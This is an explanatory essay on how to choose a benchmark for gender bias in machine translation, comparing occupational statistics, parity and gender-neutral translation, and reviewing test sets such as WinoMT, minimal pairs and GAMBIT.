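# Choosing a benchmark for gender bias in machine translation: occupational statistics, equal shares and gender-neutral translation compared

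## How translation forces a choice of gender

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another, by services such as Google Translate and DeepL and increasingly by general-purpose chat models. Languages differ in how much a speaker has to reveal about the gender of the person being discussed. A translation therefore sometimes has to specify a gender that the original doesn't, and the system has to choose one. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on gender in machine translation, the earliest from 2016.

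### Three kinds of language

Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser (2016), in *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, sort languages into three types according to where gender shows.

Genderless languages, such as Hungarian, Turkish, Finnish and Basque, mostly don't mark a person's gender. The Turkish pronoun *o* means both "he" and "she", and *öğrenci* is a student of any gender. A speaker can specify gender by adding a word like "woman" or "male". Pronouns that don't distinguish gender are common. In *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, Siewierska found no gender distinction in the stand-alone personal pronouns of 254 out of 378 languages.

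English is a natural gender language. "Doctor", "neighbour" and "student" fit anyone, and gender appears mainly when a pronoun comes along: "he" or "she".

French, Spanish and Greek are grammatical gender languages, in which every noun has a gender, even nouns for objects (the Spanish word for "table" is feminine and the word for "desk" is masculine). A noun that refers to a person usually matches that person's gender, and articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun. In French, "the teacher" is *l'enseignant* for a man and *l'enseignante* for a woman. Even when a noun has only one form, the words around it usually show the gender. The Greek word for "doctor", *γιατρός*, is the same for a man and a woman, but "a doctor" is *ένας γιατρός* for a man and *μια γιατρός* for a woman.

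The boundaries between the types are not entirely sharp. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses five groups instead of three, and separates Basque from Turkish and Finnish because Basque has a few traces of gender, such as different words for a female schoolteacher (*andereño*) and a male one (*maisu*). For translation, though, the three types are mostly sufficient. Problems arise whenever the target language requires more information about gender than the source sentence contains.

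### Two worked examples

In the Hungarian sentence "ő egy orvos", *ő* means "he" or "she", *egy* means "a" and *orvos* means "doctor". Hungarian leaves out the "is". An ordinary English translation needs a subject pronoun, so the choice is between "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) reproduces a Google Translate screen from August 2020 with six such sentences entered together, all with the subject *ő*. Google Translate used "he" for the doctor, the person organising a conference and the person who is strong, and "she" for the babysitter, the person who cooks and the person who is beautiful.

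"Ő egy orvos" is a gender-ambiguous source, meaning a sentence that doesn't indicate the gender of the person it mentions. English sentences can also be ambiguous in this way, which forces a choice when the target language has grammatical gender. "The doctor is tired" becomes either *el médico está cansado* or *la médica está cansada* in Spanish, with a different article, noun and adjective. Similarly, "the actor" becomes *l'acteur* or *l'actrice* in French. But Gygax and colleagues list *médecin*, the French word for "doctor", among the job titles that lack a matching feminine form, so a run of masculine doctors in French translations may be partly due to the language's vocabulary.

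If each person must be either masculine or feminine, the number of possible translations doubles with each person whose gender the source leaves unspecified. Savoldi and colleagues give the example "The professor helped the kid", which has four Spanish versions. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, gave Google Translate an English sentence about six people walking into a bar, each identified only by occupation. The sentence has 64 possible Greek translations. Google Translate produced one with a masculine doctor, CEO and plumber, and a feminine nurse, secretary and cleaner.

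### One translation and a pattern

None of the 64 would have been a mistranslation. If the source had mentioned "her patients", a masculine doctor would be an error, but without such a clue neither gender is wrong. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues note that a single choice between *l'acteur* and *l'actrice* is neither biased nor unbiased in isolation. A human translator with the same sentence and nobody to ask would also have to guess.

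An observer can criticise the pattern in a system's guesses. Translating "doctor" as masculine once is not evidence of anything, but doing so in a hundred different sentences is evidence of a rule, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

To look for such rules, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built a test set of 9,805 short English texts covering 436 occupations, with about 22 texts for each. They had six systems, including Google Translate and Claude 3.5, translate the texts into French and Greek. On average, 374 of the 436 occupations got the same gender in more than 80% of their texts, and 293 got the same gender in every text. Only about 30 had a more even split, with each gender used in 30% to 70% of the texts. If the systems had been guessing case by case, most occupations would have appeared in both genders. Changing the context, for example from a news report to a conversation,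 usually made little difference. The great majority of the occupations that strongly favored one gender were translated as masculine, while nurses, midwives and cleaning supervisors were among the few translated mostly as feminine.

Newer systems show the same pattern. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) used 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, to translate 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish and, where the system allowed it, French. All 15 favoured masculine forms. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems consistently made mostly feminine.

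This tendency to use masculine forms when the source gives no gender is called the masculine default. It varies with a model's training. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) took English sentences about people at work, replaced each "he" or "she" with "they", and counted the genders in the Italian output. Llama 2, an older open model, used the masculine in 85% of the cases where software could detect a gender. A version with further training on translation data had the same rate. A third version, also trained to follow translation instructions, used the masculine in 75%.

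### Where the masculine default comes from

The usual explanation is that systems learn which gender to choose from their training text. Google Translate learns from hundreds of millions of existing translations on the web (Kuczmarski, 2018, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*), while chat models learn mostly from text without paired translations. Training leads both to assign high probability to words that appeared in similar contexts. Given "ő egy orvos", the system calculates a probability for each possible English opening. If the training text referred to doctors more often as "he" than "she", "he" starts with a higher probability.

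Two frequencies affect that probability. The first is how often masculine and feminine words appear overall, and masculine words are more common. The historian of science Londa Schiebinger wrote in 2014 that translation tools default to "he" because it occurs more often on the web. Sczesny and colleagues cite a study of older text, 800,000 Reuters news messages from 1996 and 1997, in which "he" outnumbered "she", and another of about 1.2 million American books, in which the share of feminine pronouns was higher when women's status was higher. The second frequency is how often a particular job appears with masculine or feminine words. According to Farkas and Németh, a model trained on text in which "doctor" often appears with "man" will connect the two. Associations of this kind would explain why nurses are translated as feminine, which the overall frequency of masculine words cannot explain.

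Another reason to choose the masculine in French or Spanish is that, by convention, the masculine form refers to mixed groups and people whose gender is unknown, as well as to men. Murillo and colleagues attribute the masculine default in their results to this convention and to the high frequency of masculine forms that comes with it.

A system that writes *el médico* for a doctor about whom nothing is known isn't necessarily asserting that the doctor is a man, since the traditional grammatical convention is to use the masculine. But readers don't seem to understand the masculine as neutral. Gygax and colleagues describe experiments in which French readers had trouble accepting that a woman could belong to a group named in the masculine plural, even after the experimenters told them to read the form as covering everyone. Convention is an even weaker defence for "he is a doctor" in English,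 because careful writers have largely stopped using "he" to cover everyone. One count that Sczesny and colleagues report found no generic "he" in the journals of the American Psychological Association from 1985 onward.

People also sometimes assume a man when the gender isn't given. *Beyond She and He*, a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, describes a study in which people read about someone in Finnish or Turkish, whose pronouns don't mark gender, and then picked the picture that seemed to show that person. They mostly picked men.

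The last step, choosing the output, turns a lean towards one gender into a near-certainty. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. If the software always outputs the more probable word, it will write "he" every time. Many translation systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations going and looks for the most probable complete one. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) note in *First the Worst* that beam search exaggerates whatever demographic leanings a model already has.

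*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) measured the effect by comparing beam search with sampling, in which the software draws words at random in proportion to their probability. With sampling, the system recovered 35% of the instances of "she" in the human reference translations, compared with 4% with beam search. The two set-ups had the same score for overall translation quality, but the researchers had to cut the beam-search model's training short to match the scores, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

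Chat models normally sample their output, so they can translate the same sentence with different pronouns on different runs. Murillo and colleagues turned off sampling for several of their models to make the results repeatable, and they concede that this differs from everyday use.

### Ways around the choice

A translation system can avoid choosing one gender by returning two translations. Google began doing this in 2018 for some gender-neutral words. Before that, according to *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018), it had translated the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" into the masculine. By the time Farkas and Németh published, the feature covered Hungarian, but only for single sentences and only into English. In February 2025, Savoldi and colleagues entered two short Finnish sentences, one about a doctor and one about a nurse, both with the genderless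 pronoun *hän*. Google Translate and DeepL each returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." As of June 2026, Google still noted on its help page that the feature doesn't work with all of the service's options. Progress may be slow because some sentences have too many possible translations for users to read, such as the bar sentence, which has 64.

A system could also avoid gender altogether. English has "they are a doctor", and French has *la personne*, which is grammatically feminine but applies to anyone. But the systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested kept the ambiguity in fewer than 15% of cases on average, and assigned a gender in the rest.

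### What an audit does

An audit tests those choices systematically. The auditor runs a set of gender-ambiguous sentences through the system, counts how many people are translated as masculine, feminine or neither, and compares the totals with a benchmark, the standard for what the totals should be. The output is called biased if it departs from that benchmark.

Most of this could be done with any description of a person. Farkas and Németh found a gender pattern in translations of words such as "strong" and "beautiful", just as there is for "doctor". But audits have concentrated on occupations, and four of the eleven widely used test sets that Savoldi and colleagues list evaluate occupation words. This is partly because occupations are convenient to test. Job titles are easy to collect, most English ones apply to anyone, and governments record how many men and women hold each job but don't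 keep such figures for traits like strength.

The choice of gender may matter more in job titles. Sczesny and colleagues review experiments in which women showed less interest in a job when the advertisement used a masculine title. In one Austrian study, people judged men a better fit than women for a chief executive's post when the advertisement used the masculine form, but judged the two equally suited when it gave both the masculine and feminine forms. People wrote the advertisements in these experiments, so the evidence about machine translation is indirect, but a translated advertisement can present the same wording to the same readers.

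Savoldi and colleagues found no consensus on what an unbiased system would be, or on whether one is possible. Auditors have four main benchmarks to choose from. With occupational statistics, the share of feminine forms for "doctor" should follow the share of doctors who are women in official figures. With perception ratings, it should follow how masculine or feminine survey respondents say the job is. Parity means equal shares of feminine and masculine forms, either within each occupation or over the whole test set, regardless of who does the work. Under gender-neutral translation, the output should leave gender unspecified when the source does, so "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" both count as errors.

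## Defining bias as deviation from a standard

Farkas and Németh start from a definition they credit to the statisticians Freedman, Pisani and Purves, in which observations are biased if they deviate systematically from an existing or theoretical benchmark. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased because its readings all deviate in the same direction from the benchmark, the person's true weight. A scale that reads a little high on some days and a little low on others is imprecise but not biased.

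A scale's readings can be compared with the true weight, but the Hungarian sentence "Ő egy orvos" ("He/she is a doctor") doesn't specify a gender to compare a translation with, so the auditor has to supply a benchmark. The definition also leaves the auditor to choose what quantity to observe, how to measure its distance from the benchmark, and at what level to pool the results.

### The four parts of the definition

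The quantity observed is usually the share of feminine or masculine forms, and this share depends on which translations are counted. Suppose a system translates 100 sentences and produces 60 masculine forms, 20 feminine forms and 20 that leave gender open. Feminine forms make up 20% of all the translations and 25% of the gendered ones. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues score only the gendered ones, partly because a reference distribution (a benchmark stated as shares of feminine and masculine forms) typically has no neutral category. An auditor whose benchmark is gender-neutral translation would instead count the 20 neutral forms as successes.

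The benchmark can be an existing one, such as occupational statistics or perception ratings, or a theoretical one, such as parity or gender-neutral translation, which no survey could confirm or refute. An existing benchmark describes a particular place and time. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive only in Pittsburgh. Its model may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it probably has a lot relative to driving across the United States. Similarly, a Hungarian–English system could match the share of women among doctors in Hungary but not in the United States.

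The size of a deviation depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the benchmark. Danks and London cite US figures in which women are 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Suppose a system uses feminine forms for none of the engineers and for 89.2% of the pathologists. Both results are 7.8 percentage points too low, but relative to the benchmark, the system leaves out all of the women engineers and only 8% of the women pathologists.

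Applying the word "systematically" also requires a rule, because small samples can differ from any benchmark by chance. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had roughly 22 texts for each occupation. With 22 texts, a system that chose masculine or feminine at random with equal probability would use the masculine 14 or more times in about one occupation out of seven.

Pooling occupations can hide deviations from parity. ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, puts medical doctors in group 221 and nurses and midwives in group 222, both within group 22, health professionals. Suppose a test set has 100 sentences about doctors and 100 about nurses, and the system translates every doctor as masculine and every nurse as feminine. Half of the forms for health professionals as a whole are then feminine, which is parity, even though the system is as far from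 parity as possible within each occupation.

For their own audit, Farkas and Németh define machine bias more narrowly, as amplification of the gender segregation that already exists between occupations. To count as biased, the output has to be more lopsided than the workforce in the same direction. Some systems are therefore biased under the general definition but not under the narrower one. If 90% of nurses are women and a system makes every nurse masculine, the output is 90 points away from the workforce, but it reverses the segregation instead of amplifying it. The general definition is probably better for an auditor worried about the masculine default.

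### Statistical bias and wrongful bias

Danks and London use "bias" to mean "deviation from a standard", which they describe as an older and more neutral sense of the word. A bias in this sense isn't automatically wrong. They sort biases by the kind of standard, so a statistical bias deviates from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population, and a moral bias deviates from a moral norm. The 7.8% share of women in aerospace engineering is a statistical bias relative to the general population, which is about half female. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on why so few women do the job and what the share ought to be, and nobody can work out either from the figure alone.

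A system can deviate from a standard without doing any obvious harm. If it writes "they are a doctor" for every doctor, it produces no masculine or feminine forms and so can't match the occupational statistics, but it's hard to name anyone it harms. A system can also match an unjust standard exactly. If a country's medical schools refused to admit women, so that every doctor was a man, a system that wrote "he" for every doctor would match that country's statistics, and its translations would repeat the results of the exclusion.

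Developers sometimes have a reason to introduce a statistical bias on purpose. Danks and London give the example of an algorithm that allocates healthcare. Its decisions will affect what the population looks like in future, so its developers might train it on data with the distribution they want instead of the one that exists. Similarly, a developer who tuned a translation system to make half of all aerospace engineers feminine would be choosing a share 42 percentage points away from women's actual share of that occupation in the US.

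Danks and London add in a footnote that statistical gaps may be more informative in one direction than the other. Women have a history of facing discrimination at work because of their gender and men don't, so a shortage of women in a job is more likely to be a sign of discrimination than a shortage of men. They allow that something objectionable may be keeping men out of speech pathology too. In an audit, then, a masculine deviation and a feminine deviation of the same size needn't be equally serious, and any choice of how to weight them involves a moral assumption.

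Current definitions still mix the two kinds of bias. Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* defines the term as covering "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes. But "unjust" and "inaccurate" are separate complaints, and the system in the country without women doctors could be called unjust but not inaccurate.

### Deviation and favouritism

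The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar definition in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). According to a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly understands bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. He distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word from a harmless one. A judge who is harder on defendants of one race is biased in the pejorative sense, because the judge departs from a genuine norm of impartiality. The harmless sense applies to a biased coin, which departs from the standard of a fair coin.

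Berker (2025) argues in *Comments on Kelly* against positing any harmless sense of "biased". If Berker is right, an auditor can't call a system biased and then explain that she only meant it statistically. She can avoid the dispute fairly easily by writing "30 points away from parity" when that is all she has measured, and reserving "biased" for deviations she is prepared to call wrong.

The reviewer mainly objects that Kelly's definition is too broad. Some people mispronounce the same word every time, or make the same mistake whenever they do long division. These are systematic departures from a standard, but they don't seem to be biases. Kelly acknowledges that such cases seem to count against his definition, but replies that he is offering an explication, which sharpens a concept for theoretical purposes and may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer doesn't think these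 departures are marginal, and gives the example of a basketball referee who always gets one rule wrong, penalising the attacker when the defender is at fault, but does so equally often for both teams. The referee is incompetent, but it seems odd to call him biased because he doesn't favour anybody.

A translation system that tossed a fair coin for every ambiguous pronoun would consistently use too many feminine forms for aerospace engineers and too many masculine forms for speech pathologists, compared with the US workforce. With occupational statistics as the benchmark, this system is badly biased under the statistical definition, but it hardly seems biased in the everyday sense, because it treats women and men the same. So deviation from a benchmark is probably not sufficient for gender bias, and an auditor should also check which gender the deviation favours.

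Kelly traces many biases to a failure of symmetry, which requires treating like cases alike. The reviewer points out that the cases have to be alike in relevant respects. A judge isn't biased for convicting only the defendants with overwhelming evidence against them. "Ő egy orvos" and the same sentence about a nurse both leave gender unspecified but name different occupations. If occupation is relevant to the choice of pronoun, a system may treat the two sentences differently, and occupational statistics are one guide to how differently. If it's irrelevant, the system should treat them the same, as it would under gender-neutral translation or parity within each occupation. (A system that always writes "he" also treats the two sentences the same, but it doesn't treat women and men alike.) Much of the disagreement over benchmarks is about whether occupation is relevant.

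### Descriptive accuracy and normative correctness

Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, distinguish two ways for a language system to be right. It is descriptively accurate if it represents the world as it is, and normatively correct if it represents the world as it ought to be, according to some view of what that is. People want cameras to be descriptively accurate. Deery and Bailey imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs out anything morally objectionable, so that a photograph of a robbery doesn't show the robber's face. It would be a bad camera and would deprive the police of evidence. But people expect each other to be normatively correct, and don't excuse a sexist remark just because it accurately reflects how others talk.

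The dilemma in Deery and Bailey's title arises when an output is normatively wrong because it is descriptively accurate. They discuss image searches for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Search results showing 5% women would repeat the imbalance, while results showing more women would hide the evidence of it. Deery and Bailey doubt that search results are descriptively accurate, and if the results aren't, there is no dilemma.

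The same goes for much of the masculine default. If 45% of the workers in an occupation are women, a system that always uses the masculine for it is 45 points from the workforce share and 50 points from parity. It does badly by either standard, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters for occupations like aerospace engineering, where the workforce itself is far from parity.

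For most purposes, Deery and Bailey treat translation like the camera. They hold that a sexist source sentence requires a sexist translation, and they fault Google Translate for rendering a Turkish text about John's brother, a nurse, with "she". But for "O bir doktor", the Turkish equivalent of "ő egy orvos", they accept either pronoun. The comparison with a camera fails here because the sentence contains no gender for the system to record. To be descriptively accurate, the translation has to be accurate about something other than the sentence, such as doctors in general.

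Deery and Bailey use "descriptive accuracy" mostly to mean accuracy about how people use language. A model that associates "she" with "nurse" is accurate in this sense if people write about nurses that way. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues adapt the distinction between descriptive accuracy and normative correctness for translation. They rename descriptive accuracy "predictive accuracy" and measure it against reference data such as labour statistics, and they equate normative correctness with parity. But a system could faithfully reproduce the pronouns in its training text and still differ greatly from labour statistics if writers mention male doctors disproportionately often. Parity is also only one view of how translations ought to be, and gender-neutral translation has at least as good a claim to be normatively correct.

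"Predictive accuracy" is also a slightly misleading name. Suppose that 70% of the people in an occupation are men, and that the people in the test sentences are typical of the occupation. A system that always uses the masculine will be correct for 70% of them. A system that uses the masculine at random 70% of the time will match the reference distribution, but it will be correct for only 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). The most accurate rule is to always use the majority gender. Farkas and Németh base their benchmark, the "optimal translator", on this rule. So anyone who wants a system to match the shares needs a reason other than prediction, such as fair representation.

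Deery and Bailey argue for sometimes leaving a biased output alone because it can contain ethically useful information. This argument seems fairly weak for translation. A researcher with ten thousand translations can learn how a system associates jobs with genders, but someone reading one translated email learns nothing about how many women work in medicine.

### Two assumptions about the data

Disagreements of this kind are older than the debate about translation. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) study algorithms that make decisions about people, and trace incompatible definitions of fairness to different assumptions about data. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on (the "construct space") from the available measurements (the "observed space"). For example, a college may want students with grit but have only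 applicants' scores on a questionnaire about grit.

One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect the underlying qualities. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups such as women and men hardly differ in those qualities, so any large difference in the measurements must come from somewhere else. Friedler and colleagues say the second assumption can mean either that the groups really are equal or that the decision-maker should treat them as equal, because the differences are due to circumstances outside people's control. The mathematics is the same for both readings.

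The two assumptions require different rules. Suppose one group gets lower scores on a college entrance test. If the scores are accurate, it's fair to treat applicants with similar scores similarly, and a rule that equalises admission rates will turn away some of the better applicants. If the groups are equal and the test underrates one of them, treating similar scores similarly carries the test's error into admissions, and equalising the rates corrects it. The college usually can't check which is the case. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the recorded rates will differ even if the true rates are equal, and the true rates typically can't be measured.

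"What you see is what you get" corresponds only partly to occupational statistics, and "we're all equal" only partly to parity. Someone who favours parity can accept that 7.8% of American aerospace engineers are women but deny that this figure should determine the pronouns in a translation. The second reading of "we're all equal" describes their position better, since it treats women and men as equally likely to be engineers when translating, whatever the workforce looks like. That is a decision about how to treat people, so better labour statistics couldn't refute it. Neither assumption has much bearing on gender-neutral translation, where the system doesn't guess a gender.

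### Whether the definition only moves the dispute

Defining bias as deviation from a standard may seem only to replace disagreement about whether a system is biased with disagreement about which benchmark to use. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe bias and fairness as "essentially contested concepts", philosophers' term for concepts whose proper use people go on disputing, partly because they have different values. If they are right, no definition of bias will settle the disagreement.

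Moving the dispute is still useful if it shows people what they disagree about. Two auditors who reach opposite verdicts on the same system may have treated neutral forms differently or pooled their results at different levels, which they can check by comparing their methods. If they still disagree after that, they are probably using different benchmarks. Danks and London call it "uninformative" to say only that an algorithm is biased, since this leaves out which norm the algorithm deviates from and whether the deviation is objectionable. Friedler and colleagues likewise want researchers to state their value assumptions.

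Farkas and Németh argue against parity by saying that a deviation from 50:50 doesn't necessarily make an algorithm biased, because it reflects a society in which most occupations have unequal numbers of men and women. They are right about the occupations, but their conclusion also depends on the premise that translations ought to reflect society, which a defender of parity denies. Because they state their benchmark, this gap is much easier to spot than it would be in a paper that just called the output biased or unbiased.

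Stating the benchmark doesn't guarantee an honest choice, though. A system that translates every aerospace engineer as masculine is 7.8 percentage points away from the US workforce and 50 away from parity, so its developer would have an incentive to choose the workforce benchmark. Auditors can reduce this temptation by choosing the benchmark before they see any results and giving a reason for it.

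### Who is harmed, and how

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined the motivations of 146 papers on bias in language technology, eight of them about machine translation. They found that 16% of the papers gave only vague motivations or none, and that 32% had no apparent normative concern and often focused on system performance. One of their examples is a translation paper that objected to skewed training data because it leads to translation errors. Even papers with clear motivations often failed to explain who was harmed and how. The translation papers also had different conceptions of bias and so proposed different techniques.

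Blodgett and colleagues divide harms into two main types. Allocational harms occur when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly. Representational harms occur when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers they surveyed mentioned allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right.

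Unlike the statistical definition, this advice helps with choosing a benchmark, because different harms call for different benchmarks. If the worry is that readers keep seeing male doctors and female nurses, the auditor needs to compare each occupation with parity separately. If the worry is that women are disappearing from translated text in general, parity over the whole test set may be enough. Blodgett and colleagues also list as a harm language that misrepresents how social groups are distributed in the population, and occupational statistics are the natural benchmark for checking that. None of these comparisons include people who are neither women nor men, and of the four main benchmarks only gender-neutral translation allows for them.

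The survey covers papers available before May 2020, but *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) observes that research on gender bias in translation still rarely involves the people who use it or looks at how the bias might affect them. It also repeats an earlier argument that the two types of harm overlap in translation. A translation service is a resource, so if it under-represents women, they may not have equal access to it. For example, a woman who has to correct several masculine forms before sending a translated job application gets a worse service than a man who doesn't, even if the employer never sees the uncorrected version.

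## Preparing the test sentences and counting the results

An auditor first has to separate the test sentences that indicate the person's gender from those that don't. A translation of "The doctor finished her shift" is wrong if it makes the doctor male, but when the source sentence leaves gender open, only the pattern over many sentences can show bias.

In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) build this distinction into their scoring. They label each mention of a person in an English sentence as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and then label the genders in the Italian translation. If the Italian changes a stated gender, they count an error. If it gives a gender to an ambiguous person, they count this towards bias but not as an error. They used natural sentences, and 909 of their 1,559 English labels were "ambiguous", a label that also covers words like "I" and "you".

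Sorting the sentences requires checking names and job titles as well as pronouns such as "he" and "she". Rescigno and colleagues generally label names as ambiguous, because a name is unreliable evidence of gender, except for those of well-known public figures. Farkas and Németh left out Hungarian job titles that indicate gender, such as *védőnő* (a kind of health worker), which ends in the word for "woman". They also left out religious occupations and *színész* ("actor"), which can refer to anyone but is more common for men.

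### Correctness as the benchmark

When a source sentence states a person's gender, the benchmark is whether the translation keeps it, so the auditor doesn't need a reference distribution. If the source is about a woman who works as an aerospace engineer, the translation should use feminine forms, however few women do the job.

The best-known test set of this kind is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). It has 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". Here "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor should be feminine in the translation. Software pairs the English occupation with the matching word in the translation and works out that word's gender from its form and article. To check the software, native speakers labelled 100 translations for each system and language.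 They agreed with the software 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time.

In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues found that Google Translate got the gender right in 53% of cases for Spanish and 64% for French. All the systems they tested did better when the person's gender was stereotypical for the job. They used US labour statistics to sort the sentences by stereotype, not to judge whether a translation was right. In one experiment, they put "pretty" before each female character's job and "handsome" before each male character's, and Google's accuracy for Spanish rose by ten percentage points. A system that used the pronoun properly wouldn't have needed this hint, because the pronoun already gave the gender.

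Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, argue for measuring gender bias only through errors of this kind. When the source leaves gender open, no choice of gender is wrong, and people can disagree about what the system should have done. But translating "My nurse is a good father" with a feminine nurse is clearly an error. The paper's test set links each job to a word such as "father", "sister" or "herself", and the researchers used grammatical rules to exclude any sentence where a pronoun could refer to someone else. WinoMT is less strict, since the doctor in the example could be asking the nurse to help another woman.

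The larger of the two versions tested of M2M-100, an open translation model, gave the right gender in 61% of French translations and the wrong one in 28%. The remaining 11% were inconclusive. Its accuracy was 12 percentage points lower for men in stereotypically female jobs than for men in stereotypically male ones, and 26 points lower for women in stereotypically male jobs than for women in stereotypically female ones.

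These tests are much easier to defend than any test that depends on a reference distribution, but they don't measure the masculine default. A system could score 100% and still write "he" for every doctor whose gender the source doesn't give. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) compared "he", "she" and "they" versions of WinoMT sentences by drawing 128 translations of each and measuring how much the translations varied. An unbiased system's translations should vary more when the source uses "they". High accuracy on the sentences with a stated gender didn't correlate with appropriate variation, so an auditor can't substitute one test for the other.

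### Minimal pairs and "Prior Bias"

Another weakness of ordinary accuracy is that a system can get half of a balanced test set right by ignoring the pronouns and always using the masculine. Manna and colleagues therefore also report minimal pair accuracy, which they introduced in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025). A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The pair counts as correct only if the Italian has *la bibliotecaria* for "she" and *il bibliotecario* for "he". A system that always uses the masculine scores zero, and so does one that always follows the stereotype.

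TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 with extra training for translation, scored 58.6% on ordinary accuracy but only 36.7% on pairs. Llama 2 itself scored 48.9% and 13.1%. Some of the drop is expected because a pair needs two right answers. Random guessing would get about 50% of the sentences and 25% of the pairs right. By that comparison, TowerInstruct makes some use of the pronouns, while Llama 2 scores well below chance on pairs because it so often gives both versions the same gender. Of the pairs that Llama 2 did get right, 73% were about stereotypically female jobs. It never used the feminine *la meccanica* for a mechanic.

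The 58.6% also slightly understates TowerInstruct's accuracy. WinoMT includes 240 sentences that use a neutral pronoun and so don't state a gender. TowerInstruct's accuracy was 72.9% for men and 52.0% for women, which gives 58.6% overall only if the 240 neutral sentences stay in the total and all count as wrong. Without them, its accuracy would be about 62.5%. An auditor can avoid this problem by sorting the sentences before counting the results.

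Manna and colleagues use "Prior Bias" for the split between masculine and feminine forms in translations of the "they" versions, which contain no clue to gender. The masculine share was 75.2% for TowerInstruct and 85.3% for Llama 2. No answer is correct for these sentences, so the measure is a raw share that must be compared with a benchmark before it can show bias. Over the whole test set, TowerInstruct's share is about 25 percentage points above an equal split. Its distance from occupational statistics would depend on which jobs the sentences mention.

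The two measures are useful together because low pair accuracy means that a system often ignores clues, and the "they" sentences show which gender it defaults to. But both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the tests covered only English to Italian, so the method will probably stay of interest longer than the scores.

### Short templates and fuller texts

The simplest way to produce ambiguous sentences is to use a template. Farkas and Németh put 742 Hungarian job titles into the frame "ő egy …" ("he/she is a …") and ran the sentences through Google Translate in April 2020. Because only the job title changes, any difference between the pronouns in two translations must come from the title. Templates also take little work to write, and an auditor can easily confirm that they contain no other clue to gender.

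However, the result may depend on the template. Hungarian speakers can drop the article *egy* and say "ő orvos", which also means "he/she is a doctor". Farkas and Németh show that leaving out the article or starting the sentence with a capital letter could change the English pronoun. They kept the lower-case version with the article because earlier research had used it. This makes the studies comparable, but the wording isn't necessarily representative. With one sentence per job and a deterministic system, each occupation comes out as either 0% or 100% feminine, and a capital letter can switch it from one to the other.

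They also tried adding adjectives, with these results:

| Sentence | Translated as "she" | Translated as "he" | Pronouns changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation only | 21% | 79% | – |
| "good" | 16% | 84% | 5% |
| "very good" | 14% | 86% | 7% |
| "bad" | 10% | 90% | 11% |
| "very bad" | 9% | 91% | 12% |

All but one of the changes were from "she" to "he". Farkas and Németh conclude that the occupation matters more than the adjective, which is true of the whole list. But only 21% of the occupations originally had "she", and "very bad" removed more than half of those pronouns. Farkas and Németh suggest that more complex sentences may make "he" more likely, but say this needs testing. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because "good" and "bad" each add one word, yet "bad" changed twice as many pronouns.

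Newer test sets vary the wording. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) combines occupations with adjectives in ambiguous sentences. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues vary the wording more in GAMBIT-MT (later renamed GAMBIT), a set of 9,805 English texts. They first tried to collect real texts, but a search of more than 250,000 yielded examples for only 43 of the 436 ISCO-08 groups, and many of these were repetitive. So they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write texts for the job titles in every group, divided equally between short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. Experts with doctorates in gender studies, social policy and sociology then removed any text that wasn't fluent or that revealed the person's gender.

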